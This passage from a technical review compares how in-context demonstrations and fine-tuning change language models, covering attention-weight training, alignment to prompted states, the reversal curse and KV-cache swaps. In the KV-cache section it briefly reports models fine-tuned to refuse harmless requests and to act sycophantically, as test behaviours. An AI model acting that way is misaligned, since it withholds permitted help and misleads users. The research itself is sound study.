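It is also unclear where key-value fine-tuning belongs in the table. The model merges W_Q and W_K into one matrix, so training "all weights" changes queries as well as keys. If W_Q put no weight on the constant 1 after pretraining and then stayed fixed, no change to W_K could give every question the same score, so fine-tuning could not reach the solution that destroys in-context learning. Lee and colleagues also trained versions with separate W_Q and W_K. Training W_V alone on the zero-shot loss gave the lowest error on the opposite task with 20 demonstrations, but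 they did not train W_K and W_V as a pair.

### The same trade-off in a language model

Lee and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using exam questions from MMLU. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 humanities questions without demonstrations, with reasoning written by GPT-4.1 mini. All runs used rank-128 LoRA. They then tested the model with no demonstrations and with seven, on the humanities and on other subjects, including science and mathematics (STEM).

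| Matrices trained | Humanities, zero-shot | Humanities, 7 demonstrations | STEM, zero-shot | STEM, 7 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 70.1% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| W_Q, W_K and W_V | 69.3% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| W_Q | 66.1% | 68.6% | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| W_K | 66.4% | 69.1% | 70.8% | 74.1% |
| W_V | 70.2% | 67.8% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| W_V, with a loss on demonstrations too | 69.6% | 68.4% | 52.3% | 65.3% |

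Training W_V alone improved zero-shot accuracy on the humanities slightly more than training all three matrices and reduced accuracy with demonstrations less, which fits the theory. The loss on demonstrations also behaved roughly as predicted, with seven-shot results better on the humanities and worse on STEM.

Training only the value weights did not fully preserve in-context learning. Demonstrations raised the original model's humanities score by 6.5 points, but after value training, demonstrations lowered the score by 2.5 points, slightly less than the 3.2-point drop after training all three matrices. Demonstrations still helped on the humanities after training W_Q or W_K alone, but those runs had gained much less from fine-tuning.

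The differences are also small for a test set of 1,000 questions split across four subject groups. If the groups are about equal in size, the 1.7-point advantage of training W_V alone over training all three matrices in the second column is about four questions. Training three matrices at the same rank also changes more weights than training one, which could itself cause more damage.

Because the training data may have included similar exam questions, Lee and colleagues added a task the model was unlikely to have learned. The model had to choose which of four ranges contained a question's word count. The original model scored 26.7% zero-shot, close to chance. With seven demonstrations, the value-trained model scored 47.8% and the fully trained one 46.6%. Lee and colleagues treat this result only as supporting evidence because the gap is so small.

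### Training attention to use demonstrations better

The damage in these experiments comes from training without demonstrations. If the training prompts contain demonstrations, changing the attention weights can make a model better at using them. In attention-behaviour fine-tuning, Cho and colleagues train W_Q and W_K on a loss that looks only at attention. It applies to heads that already attend mainly to the demonstrations' labels when the model is about to answer. For each such head, the loss is

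A · (attention to wrong labels) + B · (1 − attention to the right label),

where the last term is added up if several demonstrations have the right label. Suppose A is 0.5, B is 1, and a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the right label and 0.3 to wrong ones. The loss is 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65. Moving the attention to 0.8 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.25. The model's answer does not enter the loss at all, and W_V stays fixed, so any improvement has to come from where attention goes.

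Average accuracy on eight classification datasets rose from 45.9% to 63.2% in GPT-2 Large and from 66.6% to 80.2% in Llama 3 8B after training on 512 prompts of four demonstrations each. When Cho and colleagues applied the loss to every head instead of only those that attend to labels, Llama 3 8B reached just 70.4%. Evidently, the loss disrupts something useful that the other heads do for in-context learning.

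In a compressed version of Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of prompts scored higher than the attention method on the training datasets, at 78.3% against 72.5%. It scored lower on other datasets, at 61.7% against 64.3%, and both fell below the original model's 66.0%. The comparison was very uneven, because ordinary fine-tuning trained about 500 million parameters and the attention method trained 6.8 million.

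Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, selected which attention heads to train. They ran Mistral-7B on film reviews with arbitrary labels and found a direction in its hidden states that corresponded to words such as "happy" and "sad". They shifted each head's activations along this direction, one head at a time, and measured the effect on the correct label. Only a small share of the heads, mostly in layers 18 and 19, had much influence. These heads attended to the labels of matching demonstrations. Swapping the attention that 20 of them gave to the two labels reduced accuracy from 100% to 11%.

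Their method, Pinpoint SFT, trains the query, key, value and output weights of 32 of the model's 1,024 heads. The training prompts contained demonstrations from 17 datasets, with randomly chosen labels in place of the usual ones. The table compares Pinpoint SFT with training 32 random heads and with training the whole model, including the feed-forward weights. Task accuracy is the average over four classification datasets, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

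| Weights trained | Number trained | Task accuracy | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, 5 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 52.5% | 54.7% |
| Whole model | 7.3 billion | 73.3% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| 32 random heads | 0.08 billion | 75.7% | 39.1% | 37.3% |
| 32 selected heads | 0.08 billion | 83.7% | 52.4% | 54.1% |

Training the selected heads gave task accuracy 8 points higher than training the same number of random heads and kept nearly all of the model's general knowledge, so the choice of heads mattered. Training 64 heads gave almost the same task accuracy, and training 128 gave slightly less. The gains extended beyond classification to three tasks that involve changing lists of numbers, where average accuracy with four demonstrations rose from 69.8% to 80.0%.

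The whole-model result is weaker evidence about attention and feed-forward weights than it seems. A score of 23.2% on four-choice questions is below chance, which suggests that the training broke the model. Sun and colleagues used the same settings for every method and did not carefully tune the learning rate, and a rate that suits 80 million weights may well be too high for 7.3 billion. They also did not train the feed-forward weights alone, so the experiment cannot show whether those weights caused the damage.

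### What a sufficient set of weights leaves open

If training a few matrices gives good accuracy on a task, those matrices are sufficient for learning it, but demonstrations may act through different ones. Many different sets of weights are sufficient. Training W_Q and W_V together works well in GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, and training W_V alone works nearly as well. Training 32 randomly chosen heads improved Mistral-7B's task accuracy by 7 points. In Petrov and colleagues' small transformers, LoRA on the feed-forward weights was enough to learn a counting task. Some of these sets do not overlap, so success with one of them cannot identify the weights that matter for demonstrations.

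Attention-behaviour fine-tuning and Pinpoint SFT provide better evidence about how models use demonstrations, because their training prompts contain demonstrations and the researchers chose the heads for their role in in-context learning. Their results show that some heads help the model use demonstrations and that training can improve those heads. Key-value fine-tuning on single examples gives the model no demonstrations to use, so it may succeed through a different process.

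The same matrix can do different things during in-context learning and after value training. In Lee and colleagues' pretrained layer, W_V passes on the labels in the prompt, and the similarity scores determine how much each one counts. After value training, W_V also contains a copy of the target task's weights, which the layer uses to answer when the prompt has no labels. With inputs of 1,000 numbers, the zero-shot error would be only about 0.002. The value-trained layer without demonstrations would give almost the same answers as the pretrained layer with a very long prompt, although the first uses the task weights stored in W_V and the second works out the task from the examples.

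## Does fine-tuning reach the same internal states and generalise the same way?

In Lee and colleagues' linear model, value training and a long prompt can produce nearly the same answers in different ways. *IA2* makes a related comparison in language models, between a model's attention outputs when it gets a few examples as demonstrations and those after fine-tuning on the same examples. The tests used Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights, on SST-2, AGNews and other datasets.

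The researchers fine-tuned the model until the loss on held-out examples stopped falling. For 100 test questions, they then calculated the cosine between the two sets of attention outputs in each layer, at the tokens where the model gives its answer. The cosines were low overall, but higher near the first and last layers than in the middle layers, where other studies had found task vectors.

This counts against the idea that fine-tuning rebuilds the middle-layer state that demonstrations produce. Fine-tuning could still reproduce a function vector, which comes from a few heads, even if the rest of the attention output differed. A low cosine also doesn't show whether training moved the model's state towards or away from the prompted one, because that depends on how far apart the two were before training.

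The comparison does not test key-value fine-tuning either. The formulas in *IA2* allow all four attention matrices to change, but the main experiments used rank-8 LoRA to train only W_Q, W_K and W_O (the matrix that combines the heads' outputs).

### Training a model on its own prompted states

The researchers then trained each model to reproduce, without demonstrations, the attention outputs it had produced with them. Suppose there are four labelled reviews. The model labels each review with the other three as demonstrations, and the researchers record its answer and its attention output in every layer. They then remove the demonstrations, keep each review and its recorded answer, and train the weights to reduce the squared difference between the new attention outputs and the recorded ones. After this alignment stage, they fine-tune the model on the correct labels as usual.

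The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B with four examples. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH algebra contains harder ones, and SciQ contains science questions that the model answers in its own words.

| Method | SST-2 | GSM8K | MATH algebra | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 85.4% | 76.4% | 60.4% | 37.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.2% | 70.9% | 50.4% | 35.0% |
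| Alignment only | 82.7% | 77.4% | 47.8% | 6.9% |
| Alignment, then fine-tuning | 90.4% | 73.6% | 55.3% | 40.8% |

On SST-2, alignment closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and demonstrations, and the model outperformed both after further training on the labels. On GSM8K, alignment alone did best and further training lowered accuracy, though by no more than about the variation between runs. On SciQ, alignment alone did worse than the zero-shot model, which scored 15.4%. SciQ answers had to follow a set format and match the reference text exactly, so small errors could lower the score a lot.

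Ordinary fine-tuning ends far from the prompted states at least partly because its loss is on labels, and that loss is low for any internal state that leads to the right label. When the loss rewards attention outputs similar to the prompted model's, training brings them much closer.

Even a perfect match would not make the mechanism the same, because the aligned model has no demonstrations to copy labels from.

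The researchers also argue that models whose attention outputs are closer to the prompted ones are better calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy more closely. The trend has exceptions. On SST-2, for example, Qwen3-4B's average calibration error was 0.28 after alignment alone and 0.22 after ordinary fine-tuning.

A smaller experiment varied which matrices were trained. In the 1-billion-weight Llama model, alignment followed by fine-tuning reached 90.4% on SST-2 when training W_Q, W_K and W_O, 88.7% when training W_Q, W_K and W_V, and 65.7% when training only W_Q and W_K. No run trained only W_K and W_V, so it is still unknown how closely key-value fine-tuning could match the prompted states.

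### Matching the outputs instead

Context distillation trains a model to reproduce the effect of a prompt on its outputs but places no constraint on its internal states. The model first runs with the prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model assigns similar probabilities without the prompt.

*IA2* includes a version of this as a baseline for the smallest Llama models. On GSM8K, with four examples, distillation reached 36.1%, compared with 34.6% for demonstrations and 28.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the prompted model's answers. On SST-2, with eight examples, distillation reached 55.9%, compared with 77.0% for demonstrations and 52.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The difference between the tasks may come from the amount of information in the training data, since a written solution to a maths problem provides probabilities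 for up to 200 tokens and a film review for one.

Adding the loss on attention outputs to ordinary fine-tuning on the prompted model's answers raised accuracy to 37.0% on GSM8K and 66.9% on SST-2. On SST-2, the correct labels mattered even more. The Llama model reached 90.4% when it trained on them after alignment, compared with 64.7% when it trained on its own prompted answers instead. Much of the benefit on this task therefore came from combining alignment with correct labels, which goes beyond reproducing the prompt's effect.

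Context distillation therefore shows that changed weights can sometimes give a prompt's answers without the prompt, but not how the model produces them.

### Weight changes that barely overlap

The researchers also compared the weight changes themselves. Each LoRA update has a low-rank subspace, the set of directions in which it can move a layer's output. They measured the overlap between two such subspaces as

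overlap = (1/r) · ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²,

where r is the rank and the columns of U₁ and U₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The subspaces that ordinary fine-tuning reached had almost no overlap with those that alignment reached, whether alignment was used alone or followed by fine-tuning on labels. The two alignment methods overlapped with each other by 39% on average. The researchers conclude that ordinary fine-tuning can practically never reach the subspaces that alignment finds.

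That conclusion is too strong, because unrelated low-rank subspaces are also nearly perpendicular. The formula adds up r² squared dot products, and each averages 1/d for random unit vectors with d entries, so the expected overlap is r/d. For rank 8 and vectors with 2,048 entries, this is about 0.4%. Two ordinary fine-tuning runs on different examples might also overlap little, so they would make a useful baseline. The 39% is unsurprising too, because the second model started from the first one's weights and in many cases changed little afterwards.

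Perpendicular updates can even have the same effect. Suppose a layer has two inputs that are always equal in practice, so every input is (x, x). Adding 1 to either weight raises the output by x, so the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect even though they are perpendicular. The updates (1, 0) and (−1, 0) span the same subspace but have opposite effects. The overlap score is therefore little evidence of whether two updates compute the same function.

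### How questions group together inside the model

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared whole hidden states instead of attention outputs. They gave Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models 9,181 questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU and recorded the last token's hidden state in every layer. The models either received up to five demonstrations or were fine-tuned with LoRA to about the accuracy they reached with five demonstrations.

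In each layer, they grouped questions with nearby hidden states into clusters. They then scored how well the clusters matched the questions' subjects or the correct answer letters, with 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

In the early layers, demonstrations made the questions cluster by subject. The score for this clustering was below 0.27 with no demonstrations. With five, it peaked at 0.82 in Llama 3 8B, 0.72 in Llama 3 70B and 0.63 in Mistral 7B. The fine-tuned models stayed close to the zero-shot pattern. However, the demonstrations came from the same subject as the question, so the last token could pick up the subject from them. The difference between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning here may therefore come from what the prompt contains and have little to do with how the model finds the answer.

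In the later layers, fine-tuning clustered questions with the same answer letter more clearly than demonstrations did. Clustering scores were about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B and 0.2 in Mistral after fine-tuning, but below 0.05 in both with demonstrations. The scores were much closer in Llama 3 70B, at about 0.45 after fine-tuning and 0.35 to 0.40 with demonstrations. Doimo and colleagues suggest that the two methods produce more similar states as models become more accurate.

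They also note that clusters near the output become more distinct as a model grows more confident. The two versions of the largest model may therefore be similar only because both were confident about the same letters. In the smaller models, the two versions reached similar accuracy with different hidden states. The study included no interventions, so it cannot show which of these differences affected the answers.

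### Facts learned in one direction

Two methods that agree on familiar questions may still differ on new kinds of question. The best-known example is in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), which tested models on invented facts linking a name to a description. After fine-tuning on a larger version of the dataset, a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights named the person from the description 99.9% of the time when it had learned the fact in that order, but scored 0% when the question reversed the trained order. With the fact in the prompt, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed it correctly 97–100% of the time, though those prompts also included three demonstrations of reversing a fact, which made the task clearer.

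In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same dataset either as training data or in its prompt. The prompts contained facts instead of worked examples, so this is in-context learning in a broader sense. With the facts in its prompt, the model reversed nearly all of them. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, although guessing among the four names would have given 25%.

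A bias in the training data caused the near-zero score. Some names had appeared after their descriptions in training, so the model had learned to predict them. It always chose one of these names, whatever the description. For the other facts, the name came first. Next-token training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film" teaches the model to predict the film from the name, but never trains it to predict the name from the film.

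Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model write rephrasings and reversals of the training statements, and added these to the fine-tuning data. This raised accuracy to about the level reached when the facts were in the prompt. The weights can therefore store a fact in both directions. The failure came from the combination of the training objective and the word order in the data.

Attention helps explain why one copy of a fact in the prompt is enough for both directions, without such additions. In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the words that describe the film come after the name and can attend to it, so their hidden states can contain information about the name. A later question about the film can then attend to this description and retrieve the name.

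The advantage of the prompt was smaller on some other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built a large set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals on these facts, probably because other facts in the data pointed to the same conclusion. For categories that appeared in only one training fact, putting the data in the prompt helped very little. In the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat the prompt on some of these tests, including the one that required drawing a conclusion from two facts.

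When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model became much worse at reversing facts in its prompt. They also tested an invented procedure for transforming mathematical formulas, using input-output examples. With few examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more to the prompt barely helped, whereas fine-tuning kept improving.

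### Hidden shortcuts and artificial languages

Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, tested whether models notice a shortcut shared by all the examples. For example, in the sum (6 − 1) + (6 − 6) × (−10 + 1 + 2 + 13), the middle bracket is zero, so the last one can be ignored. Other tasks involved code, logical expressions and lists of connected cities. The researchers either fine-tuned seven models for one pass over 1,600 examples or gave them up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt. The table shows accuracy for four of the models on two tasks.

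| Model | Sums, fine-tuned | Sums, demonstrations | Cities, fine-tuned | Cities, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 89.9% | 63.4% | 21.3% | 35.6% |
| Yi-6B | 88.2% | 48.2% | 52.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 89.3% | 67.9% | 78.8% | 98.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.2% | 76.3% | 72.5% | 90.9% |

Demonstrations did better than fine-tuning on the cities, code and logic tasks in every model. Yin and colleagues describe fine-tuning's advantage on sums as slight and limited to Qwen models, but in their results fine-tuning leads by 21 to 40 points in three Qwen models and Yi-6B.

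Fine-tuning's lead on sums depended on the test data resembling the training data. When the test sums came from a different distribution, Qwen1.5-1.8B's accuracy fell to 32.1% after fine-tuning and 34.5% with demonstrations. When the training data also came from the new distribution, fine-tuning reached 88.2%.

Some of the gap on the other tasks may come from the answer format. On the cities task, the fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B scored 0.1% when the test data changed. The task is to say whether two cities are connected, so guessing "True" or "False" should be right about half the time. A score near zero suggests the model usually gave neither answer. Demonstrations show the required format in every prompt, which could help even if the model learns nothing about the shortcut.

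In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) criticise studies such as this one for training too little. A single pass is the right test of Dai and colleagues' claim because they proposed that procedure, but it may underestimate what fine-tuning can achieve. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 50 passes and repeated the examples in the prompt up to 16 times. They compared the best result for each method in 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights.

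Their task was to learn an artificial language from 1 to 1,024 sample strings generated by a grammar. In one language, the strings consisted of the digits 1 to 9. The researchers tested whether a model gave valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones, some of which were valid strings with a few random changes. This test makes the two methods easier to compare because it only compares probabilities from the same model.

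Fine-tuning was better than in-context learning at recognising new strings from the same language, though the gap was small in some models. On related languages with different rules, the two methods did equally well. On MultiNLI, a natural-language task, fine-tuning generalised better to new kinds of data, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that models may have seen such public datasets in pretraining.

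The study also correlated the probabilities that the two methods gave to the same strings. The methods behaved similarly when both had learned the language only partly, then diverged as they learned it better. Similar behaviour after a few examples is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Both methods might start with simple regularities, such as which symbols are common, and differ only in how they learn the rest.

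In-context learning also varied far more between models than fine-tuning did, and it depended on which tokens made up the language. Both methods used the same training strings, so the data alone cannot explain this. A more likely reason is that fine-tuning can adapt the weights to unfamiliar sequences, while in-context learning relies on what the model learned in pretraining. Gemini's trouble with nonsense names in its prompt fits this explanation.

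### Interventions on fine-tuned models

Yin and colleagues also ran a causal test on sums in GPT-Neo-1.3B. They disrupted one component at a time and ranked the attention heads by how much the output changed. Of the zero-shot model's six most important heads, five stayed in the top six after fine-tuning, but only one did when the prompt included 32 demonstrations containing a shortcut. When the demonstrations contained no shortcut, four stayed, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the change.

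This suggests that demonstrations bring in heads that fine-tuning does not. But the evidence is a ranking of six heads on one task in one small model, and a head that ranks highly under both methods may still do different things in each case.

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had the original model answer using the keys and values that a fine-tuned version had computed for the prompt, and had the fine-tuned version answer using the original's. If the original model then shows the trained behaviour, the stored keys and values are enough to produce it. The study covered 12 behaviours in three models with 4 to 8 billion weights.

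Habits such as always replying in German or refusing harmless requests mostly transferred to the original model, and mostly disappeared from the fine-tuned model when it used the original model's keys and values. Tendencies such as sycophancy followed a similar pattern, although some transferred well only when the swap included the last prompt token or the answer's tokens. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed data format or converting Hungarian spelling to sounds generally did not transfer fully, and the fine-tuned model often kept them after the swap.

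Most of the transferred effect came from a few tokens, especially in the system prompt and the chat template, which were the same in every training example. This resembles a mechanism that the algebra allows for key-value fine-tuning, in which training stores information in the key and value of a fixed token. Demonstrations also affect the answer through the keys and values of earlier tokens, so in-context learning and fine-tuning may be more alike here than their overall attention outputs suggest.

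However, Loos and Eberle did not compare their fine-tuned models with models given demonstrations in the prompt, and their LoRA updates changed the feed-forward weights as well as attention. When they used higher learning rates or trained all the weights, the fine-tuned models seemed to depend less on their stored keys and values. The split between habits and skills also suggests that the answer could vary by task. Fine-tuning may put a signal into the prompt's keys and values when the model can already do the task, but a new skill may require the changed weights while the model generates its response.

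The same swap would be especially informative after key-value fine-tuning, because only W_K and W_V would differ between the two models. If the original model used the fine-tuned model's keys and values for every prompt token except the last, the two models would differ only in how they compute the last token's keys and values. If the original model then showed the full gain from fine-tuning, the gain would come from the earlier tokens.

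Other work suggests that fine-tuning preserves many of the original model's mechanisms. *Representational Inertia* (2026) found that fine-tuned models can still process activations from the middle layers of their original versions. It also cites a 2024 study in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism for tracking objects in a text instead of replacing it. Demonstrations and fine-tuning could therefore both use the same later layers, though neither finding shows that they do.

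Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, intervened on function vectors in models fine-tuned on a series of tasks. One of their tests was HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage. After training on classification tasks, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 57.9% to 47.4% with no demonstrations, and from 58.9% to 24.2% with five. The loss with five demonstrations is much larger than the loss Lee and colleagues found after fine-tuning on exam questions.

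Adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag to the fine-tuned model restored an average of 7.3 points in one set of tests. In another case, subtracting the vector for the most recently trained task raised the score from 39.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes which task the model applies to an input, and leaves the ability to perform the old task intact. The recovery figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best result from five layers tried.

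These tests show that function vectors still work after fine-tuning, but they concern abilities the model had lost, so they don't show whether the newly trained task depends on function-vector heads. No published study appears to have removed the same function-vector heads from a model given demonstrations and from a fine-tuned copy, then compared how much of its improvement each model lost. That test would need the controls Yin and Steinhardt used to separate these heads from induction heads. It would also have to identify the important heads again after training, because Jiang and colleagues found that they change during fine-tuning.
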